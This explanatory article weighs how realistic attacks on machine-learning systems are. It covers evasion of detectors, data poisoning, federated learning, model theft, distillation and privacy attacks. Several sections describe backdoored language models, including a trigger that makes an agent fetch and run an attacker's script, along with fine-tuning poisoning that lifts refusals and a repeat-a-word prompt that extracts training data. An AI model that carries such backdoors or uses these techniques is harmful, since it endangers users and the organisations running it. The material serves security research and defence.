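All three methods need the model's parameters, and in the 2023 survey of practitioners, only about 4% of systems gave third parties both the parameters and a way to send inputs. Without the parameters, an attacker can estimate the gradient through many queries, or optimise the input against a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one. Both approaches seem to work less well outside the laboratory. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It found the attacks less effective against commercial cloud services, and attributes the difference to common mistakes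 in the earlier experiments. Raff and colleagues cite a realistic gray-box test in which at most 33% of attacks succeeded, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge.

### What attackers do instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers usually use simple tactics to beat systems that contain a model. The group included researchers from universities, Meta and Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

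They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022, the detector gave an uncertain score to 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. Most of the others looked unlike anything in the training data.

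In the 100 suspicious pages, attackers had changed the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurred the logo (23), cropped it (20), or left out the name (16). Some used several tricks on one page, and one misspelled "password". None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

The sample contains only pages that got an uncertain score, so it may miss well-optimised pages that got a confident "harmless" and never reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell for certain from a finished page how the attacker made it. In slides for a later talk, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work,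 but only weak evidence that attackers never compute gradients.

A contest in 2021 gives some idea of the effort involved. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors, which returned a phishing probability for each page. Four teams got every page past every detector:

| Place | Queries | What else we know |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
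| Second | 343 | Finished on day 41 |
| Third | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably used an automated search |

Researchers often measure an attack by the number of queries it uses, and the winners used the fewest. But they were trying to save queries because the rules rewarded it, and they took a month longer than the person in third place, who finished in 12 days. A phisher without such a rule would probably prefer the faster attack. Both the winners and the third-place entrant relied on their knowledge of how web pages work.

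In a malware contest the year before, the winning defence combined signatures of known malware, a trained model, and a layer meant to catch people probing the detector. It stopped 77% of the malware contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector by embedding each malicious program inside another program.

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this pattern to the resources an attack requires. They quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who says that building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no obvious pattern in common takes more resources than optimising the input. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Nobody has tested that bet, and it doesn't cover an attacker who needs to get only one file through.

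### Other defences, and inputs that must still work

A classifier is often only one of several defences. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for bots and scripts.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour that differs from a normal user's, such as posting very fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example with a model that detects nudity.

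Research papers usually attack the kind of model found in the application layer. A spammer with an optimised image would still need an account that looks genuine, and would have to post slowly enough to seem human. Searching for such an image by trial and error is also hard, because the automation layer blocks rapid queries and a blocked spammer can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may remove the post, ban the user, show a puzzle or wait, and its response to the same post can vary.

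These layers work well against spammers, who have to post a lot because each post earns very little. Someone who posts rarely and imitates a normal user is harder to catch, but Apruzzese and colleagues expect such attacks to be rare because they take a lot of work for little money.

The altered input must also still work for the attacker's purpose. Changing a few bytes can stop a program from running, while small changes to a photograph's pixels leave it usable. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, explains that gradients can guide an attack on a program's measured features only if the attacker can then build a real file with those features. Most research avoids this problem. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from leading security conferences, 63% ran their experiments on images and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network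 intrusion.

Attackers may have an easier route that avoids the model. Raff and colleagues discuss a proposed attack that alters a medical scan so that a model gives the wrong cancer diagnosis. Anyone who could access the scan undetected could more easily change the patient's record. Malware authors likewise have off-the-shelf "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents without machine learning.

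### Intrusion detection

The obstacles are especially clear in network intrusion detection, where a system monitors traffic for signs of an attack and alerts administrators. elShehaby and Matrawy describe them in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023, revised March 2026).

An outsider controls the packets they send, but the model receives features that the system calculates from those packets, such as the length of a connection or the size of its largest packet. The outsider usually doesn't know which features the model uses and can't edit them directly. Many features can't change freely either. For example, an outsider can't make a connection last longer while shortening all the gaps between its packets. Some features depend on how the target replies, and a careless change to a packet's header will make the receiving machine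 discard the packet.

Attackers also have difficulty testing their inputs, because the system alerts the administrators and not the sender. Some papers assume an attacker who has broken in far enough to see the model's outputs, but elShehaby and Matrawy point out that such an attacker could just use trial and error.

They found three published approaches that avoid most of these problems, each with a catch:

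| Approach | What the attacker does | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Blind changes | Adds 1 to 100 random bytes to packets | The traffic may become easier to detect, and the attacker can't tell |
| Side channels | Infers the system's behaviour from response times, processor use and lost packets | These signals also vary with network load, and collecting them takes time |
| Substitute model | Trains a model on traffic from infected machines, then alters the timing, number and size of packets | The study assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data |

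elShehaby and Matrawy also tested whether an attack would still work after the target retrained. They used three kinds of detector, retrained each one daily, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and direct control of its features. Attacks on the current model greatly reduced the accuracy of all three detectors. When the attacker used gradients from the day before, all three stayed above 90% accuracy. The test covered only three days of data from one 2018 dataset, so the benefit could be much smaller on a network where little changes from day to day.

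In their other 2026 paper, elShehaby and Matrawy tried about 2,200 configurations of neural networks for intrusion detection and found that simple networks were generally harder to fool. At the largest ε they compared, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time on a network with one hidden layer and 30 input features, but more than half the time on much deeper networks that used all the features, even after adversarial training.

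Part of this advantage may be an illusion. The simple network used a common function called ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. The gradient there is also zero, which gives the attacker less information but doesn't remove the model's mistakes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks designed for models that hide their gradients. These attacks defeated seven of nine defences from a leading conference. elShehaby and Matrawy tested only standard gradient methods, so other attacks might do better against their simple network. They also consider gradient attacks impractical in this field and use them as a worst case.

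### Road signs and other physical objects

Attacks on physical objects are also harder because the attacker doesn't control exactly what the camera or microphone records. Hammel's talk slides show an altered image of a road sign that a classifier labelled a 50 speed limit with 99.9% confidence when given the image file. Given a smartphone photo of the same altered image, the classifier labelled it a stop sign with 97.6% confidence. A change of pose had a similar effect. Noise, lighting and background can also undo the attack.

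Larger stickers survive these changes better, and researchers have fooled classifiers with stickers on real signs. But people notice larger stickers more easily, and fooling one classifier in a laboratory is weak evidence that stickers would fool a commercial car. The car passes a sign at changing distances and angles and may not rely on a single image.

Other physical attacks have similar limits. Raff and colleagues note that the printed hat that hides its wearer from face recognition worked much less well on models it wasn't designed to fool. An attack on speaker verification apparently needed a room of known size and a set distance between loudspeaker and microphone.

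Simple tricks can work on commercial cars. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an experiment where real self-driving cars stopped for "phantom" figures of people that had no depth. The researchers had guessed that the cars' developers would prioritise human outlines, and they didn't need to calculate anything. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can also cover it or take it down.

### When a hardened model is worth its cost

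Even if an attack is possible, a defence against it may cost more than it saves, because hardening a model usually lowers its accuracy. Raff and colleagues offer a way to find the break-even point. Suppose that:

- the ordinary model has accuracy A
- a share p of all inputs are attacks
- an ordinary error costs c_n and an error on an attack costs c_a
- every attack on the ordinary model succeeds
- the hardened model has accuracy A − z, on attacks as well as on ordinary inputs

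The expected cost per prediction is then:

- Ordinary model: (1 − p)·c_n·(1 − A) + p·c_a
- Hardened model: (1 − p)·c_n·(1 − A + z) + p·c_a·(1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal and cancelling the errors they share gives:

p·c_a·A = z·((1 − p)·c_n + p·c_a)

The largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is therefore:

z* = p·c_a·A / ((1 − p)·c_n + p·c_a)

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and both kinds of error cost the same, z* is 0.0095. The hardened model then has to be at least 94.05% accurate, less than one percentage point below the ordinary model. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build a hardened model.

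The answer changes greatly with the cost of an attack. The table shows the largest acceptable loss in percentage points, again for a model with 95% accuracy:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Both errors cost the same | An attack costs 10 times as much | An attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

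The 47.7 can't be taken literally, since it would allow a yes-or-no classifier that does worse than a coin toss. But the table shows that the advice against hardening depends heavily on assuming equal costs. Raff and colleagues accept that this assumption is often unrealistic. A bank can usually recover some of a bad loan to an ordinary customer, but a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

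Other assumptions in the equal-cost example also favour hardening. The example assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If only a third do, the acceptable loss of accuracy falls from 0.95 percentage points to 0.28. Hardening can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the savings have to cover that extra computation. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the hardened model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, and each error costs $10, hardening saves 4.5 cents per prediction, or $45,000 over a million predictions, before the extra training costs.

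Few companies know what share of their inputs are attacks. Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully check a random sample of predictions, which puts a probable upper limit on that share. For example, if checkers find no attacks among 3,000 random inputs, the true share is probably below 1 in 1,000, provided they would recognise an attack.

Raff and colleagues also apply their model to different levels of attacker knowledge. For evasion, they reach these verdicts:

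| Attacker's knowledge | Share of inputs that are attacks | Accuracy lost by hardening | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Low | Low | Realistic |
| Gray-box | Medium | Medium | Realistic |
| White-box | About zero | Large | Impractical |

These entries are judgements, not measurements. An attack is "realistic" here if it could happen and has a reasonable chance of success, though the attacker may well be guessing. White-box evasion is rated impractical because an attacker who has learned that much about a system usually has easier ways to do harm. That reasoning fails if the model is easy to get, as Cylance's malware detector was.

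### An optimised attack on Gmail's malware defences

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that optimised inputs can work against a deployed system. The researchers worked at Google and attacked part of Gmail's defences with the Gmail team's permission.

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be slow, so Gmail first identifies the type of file and then sends it to a scanner for that type. One of the tools it uses to identify files is a neural network called Magika. If an attacker can make Magika misclassify a malicious PDF as another file type, the file goes to the wrong scanner, and the attacker doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner.

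Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same parameters, so anyone could get white-box access. Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the start, middle and end. Nasr and colleagues chose which bytes to change by adapting a gradient method designed to optimise prompts for language models.

Researchers tested Magika, a file-type classifier, on 1,130 files of 113 types. Changing five bytes fooled it about 90% of the time, but this first test ignored whether the files would still open. They then tested seven common formats, changing only bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as comments in a PDF. Changing 13 of these bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and changing more fooled it every time.

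Getting a malicious PDF past Gmail took more than fooling Magika. The researchers, who sent the file to an account they controlled, chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed and altered it to fool older file-type checks as well as Magika. They also removed the ".pdf" ending, because Gmail appeared to send files with that ending straight to the PDF scanner. The file still opened on a Linux computer, but some recipients might have had to restore the ending themselves. An attacker could therefore have got through, but a single file isn't enough to estimate how often the attack would have worked.

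Several defences turned out to be weak:

- Gmail could use a privately retrained copy of Magika. An attack calculated on one substitute model and limited to ten bytes then succeeded only 35% of the time, but attackers could raise this by training more substitutes and fooling them all at once.
- Gmail could keep secret which parts of the file the model reads. Attackers who trained enough substitutes still succeeded more than 90% of the time.
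- Adversarial training against ten-byte changes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against fifteen-byte changes reduced it to below 90%. Attackers could still win by changing more bytes than the training had covered.

The results for retrained copies are a reason to be cautious about daily retraining in intrusion detection. elShehaby and Matrawy tested attacks calculated on a single out-of-date model, and an attacker who optimised against several models at once might do better.

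By the break-even formula, if both kinds of error do equal harm, giving up two points of accuracy for adversarial training is worthwhile only if at least about 2% of files are optimised attacks. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about one file in 5,000. Both figures are low estimates, because they assume that adversarial training stops nearly all attacks.

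As a defence, the researchers scrambled each file's bytes with a secret key before the model read them, using one round of AES encryption, and trained the model on scrambled files. Full encryption would have hidden the patterns the model needs, but one round left it accurate enough to use. Against this defence, an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models and could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail. Someone who stole both the key and the private model could still calculate an attack.

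### Where optimised evasion is realistic

In both the Gmail and Cylance attacks, outsiders could get the model, and malware authors would gain from each file that got through. Optimised evasion is realistic against other classifiers that meet both conditions, such as a phishing filter that runs inside a browser or an open-source component in a larger security system. It is also realistic against the marketplace's photo classifier if a seller has enough banned goods to make the work worthwhile.

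Raff and colleagues would add governments, banks, and companies whose models many other businesses build on, since their attackers have large resources or a lot to gain. For our bank, however, optimised evasion remains theoretical while its fraud classifier stays private. If someone stole the model, card thieves could calculate which transactions would get past it instead of guessing, so a leak would be a reason to replace the model.

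If a company adapts a public image model, an attacker can download the original and use it as a substitute to develop an attack, but the attack may not transfer to the adapted model. The company can test whether it does by running the same attack itself.

A useful test covers the whole system and uses only inputs that still work, as in the Gmail study. It should include simple tricks, such as blurred logos and packed files, which attackers are likely to try first. As a company blocks these, optimised inputs may become the easiest attack left, so Raff and colleagues advise even companies that don't need a hardened model now to plan for one in the long term.

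## Are poisoning, model theft and privacy attacks still mostly theoretical?

These attacks are still theoretical for most companies, but each is now a realistic threat to some. In 2023 Raff and colleagues judged that poisoning was unrealistic, that stealing a model was pointless, and that privacy attacks on training data were solvable. Their view of poisoning has held up worst, because later experiments needed far less poisoned data than previously assumed. Rivals have since copied leading language models on a large scale, though few other models are worth copying. Privacy attacks remain weak against large language models and work better against small models trained on sensitive records.

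### How many poisoned documents it takes

Raff and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who has to alter a lot of data could achieve more in other ways. In most of the poisoning papers in the 2023 survey of practitioners' systems, the attacker altered at least a tenth of the training data.

Poisoning even a tiny share of a language model's pretraining data takes a lot of text. Developers first pretrain the model on text from the web, then post-train it on a smaller, curated set of examples to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining text. That attacker has to supply a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for every trillion in the pretraining set.

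Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether the share of training data that is poisoned matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

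The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

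This result removes the main reason for calling the attack impractical, but the backdoor was simple. It only made the model write gibberish, which is a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents.

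### Whether an outsider can plant them

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to get chosen material into a public dataset.

The first exploits the fact that many image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions. Users have to download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domains have expired, and an attacker can buy them and serve different images. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. The researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

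They also trained a model on their own poisoned copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The attacker couldn't change the captions, so the researchers chose to replace images whose existing captions suited the attack.

The second method uses Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many training sets use snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes on a published schedule. An attacker can predict when a snapshot will reach a given article and edit the article just before, so the false text stays in that snapshot permanently.

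Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison two of the datasets, and found none. Dataset maintainers can prevent that attack by publishing a hash of each image, so that users can tell if it has changed. Six of the ten datasets added hashes, but three newer ones were released without them.

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one recent training set, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a broader route: comment sections. They estimated the chance that a comment on a random crawled page would end up in a training set:

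- 3.4% of pages had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments on those pages survived when software extracted the text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages to plant 250 documents. An attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 successful comments, which an automated spammer could post. Adverts don't work because the crawler saves a page before they load.

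However, combining these figures with the 250-document result overstates what an attacker could do. The comments averaged about 38 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, so they may also have underestimated how many sites block spam.

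### Whether the backdoor survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on models of up to 7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training text. Three still had a measurable effect after post-training: they made the models write gibberish, repeat the confidential contents of the prompt, or prefer one product or false fact over another. The fourth, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not persist through post-training. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned.

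Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results on larger models. Graf and colleagues taught models to favour one brand over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters picked the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction training, the gap was under 3 points, but it was still about 7 points in their smallest model, which had 65 million parameters.

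*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning had a more lasting effect on larger models. The researchers pretrained three models on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The table shows how often each agent did so at least once in 32 attempts.

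| Parameters | Trigger: a file path containing "anthropic" | Trigger: a rare string planted in the agent's input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file path is the more worrying trigger because an attacker could choose a name that appears in the target organisation's own folders, and an employee's ordinary request would set off the attack. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests, so those tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

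The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. Those that stated the rule directly, for example in a note about a software update, gave the 92.7% result, while those that imitated a conversation with the agent gave 3.2%. Plain prose is also harder to filter out than imitated conversations.

The two studies may disagree because they planted different behaviors. People often ask chatbots to compare brands, so ordinary post-training might correct a planted brand preference. Clean examples never include a backdoor's trigger, so training on them may do little to remove the behavior it sets off. This explanation is a guess, and all the models tested were far smaller than commercial ones.

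The 92.7% result also required about 500,000 poisoned documents, a share of 0.1%. Planting that many would take around 13 million successful comments at the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but this comes from a single training run. Hu and colleagues didn't test the file path with so few documents.

Poisoning of pretraining data is therefore realistic for companies that pretrain models on web text, especially if they then build agents. Few companies pretrain models, so the technique is niche. For a company that uses somebody else's model, poisoning remains a question for the supplier, though restricting which commands an agent may run limits the damage. The bank with the fraud classifier can ignore it.

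### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses much less data, so an attacker needs fewer bad examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refuses a harmful request. Poisoning 90 of these refusals (2%) made the models comply with harmful requests more than 90% of the time when the trigger was present. Souly and colleagues again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

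An outsider still has to get those examples into the training data. Suppose the online shop fine-tunes a model on its old support chats. A customer can write anything in a chat, but the backdoor depends on the replies, which the shop's staff write. If the shop instead trains on the assistant's own answers and selects the ones that customers rated highly, the customer can influence both the content of the replies and which ones are selected. Ninety chats from a handful of accounts would then be a realistic attack. Contractors who write or label examples already have the access they need.

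Raff and colleagues recommend attaching a digital signature to each example and its label, so that later tampering shows up. This would protect the bank's fixed records quite well, but it wouldn't help the shop, because the poisoned chats would be genuine records of what a customer had typed.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, where many devices send updates to one shared model, testing under realistic conditions made poisoning look harder.

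*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) noted that leading attacks assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of the devices. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. The researchers therefore tested attacks in which a much smaller share of devices is used to make the model generally less accurate.

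In one handwriting recognition test, the server averaged all the updates from devices. If 0.1% of the devices trained on bad data, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4%. If 0.01% sent updates designed to do damage, it fell to 73.4%. That ten-point loss is serious, although Shejwalkar and colleagues describe plain averaging as highly robust. In a system of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000, a large number but one a criminal network could conceivably control. Their case is stronger for servers with a simple defence, such as shrinking any update above a set size. With such a defence, attackers with 1% of the devices reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

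*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) re-tested published attacks, including backdoors, on devices that varied in speed, connection and data. The attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several stopped working or visibly damaged the model's performance on its normal task, which might expose the attacker.

One obstacle is that the server picks devices at random. If it picks 10 out of 100 in each round and an attack needs at least four malicious devices among them, the attacker has to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having enough. Chen and colleagues also calculate a 0.001% chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row, but this is the chance that one particular device is picked all five times. An attacker with ten devices would have at least one picked in a given round about two-thirds of the time,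 and in all five rounds about 13% of the time.

Fake devices may be a cheaper way to poison a model than hacked ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) assumes that a fake participant costs $1 and a compromised one $100. In one test with a size limit on updates, adding 179 fake participants to 3,400 honest ones cost $179 and reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. Compromising 170 of the 3,400 cost $17,000 and reduced it by 3 points. Reducing it by 17 points took about 1,460 fakes. The comparison depends on the assumed prices, but it suggests that a company should worry about how easily someone can register a thousand devices.

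Companies may also be slow to add defences. Of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 offered no stated protection against poisoning.

This kind of poisoning applies to few systems. It is realistic for a service that learns from devices anyone can register, if someone would gain from a worse model or a backdoor. When a few hospitals or banks train a model together under contract, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that bad data from one of them had no effect, so an outsider's attack is close to theoretical. It doesn't apply to other systems.

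### Malicious models on public sites

An attacker who publishes a whole model doesn't need to tamper with anyone's training data. Two attacks work this way, but only one is well documented outside the laboratory.

In the documented attack, the model file contains ordinary malware. Files in one common model format can run code as soon as someone loads them, so the attack works even if nobody uses the model. In 2024 JFrog, a software security company, reported finding about 100 models with malicious code on Hugging Face, though some may have been researchers' tests. A company can avoid most of this risk by accepting only formats that store numbers and no code, such as safetensors.

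In the other attack, the file contains no malicious code, but the model's parameters contain a backdoor or a falsehood. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, Mithril Security edited an open model to give a wrong answer about the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under a name one letter away from the original developer's. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. No file scanner would catch this, so companies have to rely on checking who published the file.

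Malicious code in a model file is a realistic threat to any company whose engineers download models. Altered parameters are a realistic threat to a company that downloads little-known models, but close to theoretical for one that gets well-known models directly from their developers. A company that only rents a hosted model has no model file to load.

### Recovering a model's parameters

Raff and colleagues asked why anyone would steal a model when they could build one. A copy is at best as good as the original, so the thief always stays behind. They note that Microsoft paid $1 billion for an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT model, and that open-source developers released much of the same capability for free a year later.

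The argument doesn't distinguish between trying to work out a model's actual parameters and training a new model to imitate its answers, which are different kinds of model theft.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered some of the parameters of commercial models through ordinary queries. The last step of a language model is a multiplication:

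z = W·h

Here h is a list of numbers that summarises the text so far, W is a matrix of parameters, and z contains a score for every token the model could write next. There may be 50,000 scores but only 1,000 or 2,000 numbers in h, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of W's 1,000 or 2,000 columns. An attacker who collects more lists than there are columns can use standard linear algebra to count the columns and recover W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

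The researchers spent less than $20 to recover this matrix from two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They estimated that recovering it from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed the features that had revealed so much about the scores.

The result shows that an attacker can extract information about a model's parameters through its interface. But W is only the last of many layers, and a thief can't run the model with that layer alone. Parameter recovery is still a theoretical way to steal a modern language model, though small models are more exposed.

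### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can imitate a model using only its outputs. Training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one is called distillation, and developers often do it with their own models. It becomes an attack when a rival does it without permission.

Oliynyk and colleagues describe three ways to measure a stolen copy of a model, and which one matters depends on the attacker's goal. Accuracy is how well the copy does the original task, which matters to someone who wants a product. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, including the same mistakes. Transferability is how often an input that fools the copy also fools the original, which matters to a fraudster using the copy to practise attacks on a bank's model.

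In February 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its Claude models. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

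That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so a per-account limit would have to be very strict to stop such a campaign. In the same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get Gemini to reveal its reasoning. Google said private companies and researchers around the world often attempted this kind of copying.

Anthropic used its announcement to argue for limits on chip exports, so it had a reason to stress the threat. Neither company measured how much the rivals' models improved. But the number of queries, far higher than in most published experiments on copying image classifiers, shows that some people will make the effort to copy a model.

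The campaigns also show where the argument from 2023 fails. Ending up slightly behind the best model is a good result for a company that is now further behind. The copier can also keep up with new releases. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Training on good answers also costs much less than discovering how to produce them.

The law may not help much after a model is stolen. Oliynyk and colleagues note that companies protect models as trade secrets, and that a model loses this protection once it leaks.

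Copying a model through queries is a realistic threat to the few companies that sell access to leading models, and to smaller ones that sell a specialised model that was expensive to build, such as one trained on years of experts' judgements. It is also a realistic threat to a fraud or malware detector that answers many queries, because attackers can practise evading detection on the copy. For most other models, including the shop's assistant and the bank's classifier, copying is still pointless.

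### Why membership inference is weak on large language models

Membership inference depends on a model making smaller errors on its training examples than on other examples, a difference that almost disappears in large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that the attacks were barely better than guessing in most settings.

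They give two reasons. The training set is enormous and the model sees each text only about once, so a single document leaves little trace. It is also often unclear whether a text counts as being in the training data, since a news story that wasn't included may share many sentences with one that was. Some earlier attacks succeeded because the test was flawed. The texts from outside the training set were newer, so the attack was detecting their date.

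In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better attack would change this. They used one of the strongest known methods, which trains many comparison models, some with a given text and some without it. The attack beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random text from the training set than to a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

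Such a weak signal is of little use for finding out who is in the training data. Suppose an attack flags 60% of the people in the data and 40% of everyone else, which is typical of an AUC of about 0.6. If one in 1,000 people is in the data, only about one flag in 670 is correct. The attack is more informative about someone the attacker already suspects, but if the attacker starts out 50% sure, a flag raises that to only 60%.

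Fine-tuned models are more exposed to membership inference, because developers often train them on a small dataset several times over. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) raised the average AUC of attacks on such models from about 0.7 to 0.9 in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*. Their method prompts the model to write text like its training data, then trains a comparison model on that text. It needs the probabilities the model assigns to words, so a service that returns only text is harder to attack.

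Even a strong membership inference attack does harm only if someone's presence in the training data is a secret, as it is for patients with a rare disease or people in debt counselling. Sometimes the secret is the developer's, and an author might use the same technique to audit whether a company trained on a pirated copy of their book, though the company might regard that as an attack.

### Reconstructing the training data

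An attacker may learn more from a model that reveals the data itself. In a well-known example of model inversion, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) started with a person's name and a face-recognition model that returned confidence scores. They adjusted an image until the model was confident that it showed that person, and the result was a recognisable face. The model was small and covered only 40 people, so each label stood for one face. In the marketplace's classifier, the label "weapon" covers many different objects, so inverting it would give a blurry picture of a typical weapon. After one face-recognition company left its data exposed online, Raff and colleagues suggested that its service should return only "match" or "no match", which would also give an inversion attack much less information.

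Language models can reproduce their training data word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while, it began to output other text, including passages it had memorised. For $200, they collected more than 10,000 memorised passages, some with people's contact details. OpenAI has since blocked that request, but a company that fine-tunes a model on confidential documents should assume that somebody will find another prompt that works.

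Raff and colleagues called these attacks solvable because of differential privacy, and noted that the US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft had used it. But those organisations mostly used it to collect or publish statistics, which is easier than protecting a language model. The usual method for models adds noise during training, so a customer can't apply it to a finished model. Removing names and duplicate records before training takes fewer resources and often helps, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

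Membership inference and reconstruction are realistic attacks on a hospital that fine-tunes a small model on patients' notes and lets outsiders query it. Model inversion is a niche attack except against face-recognition services. The bank can keep treating privacy attacks as theoretical, and a company that has trained nothing on private data can disregard them entirely.

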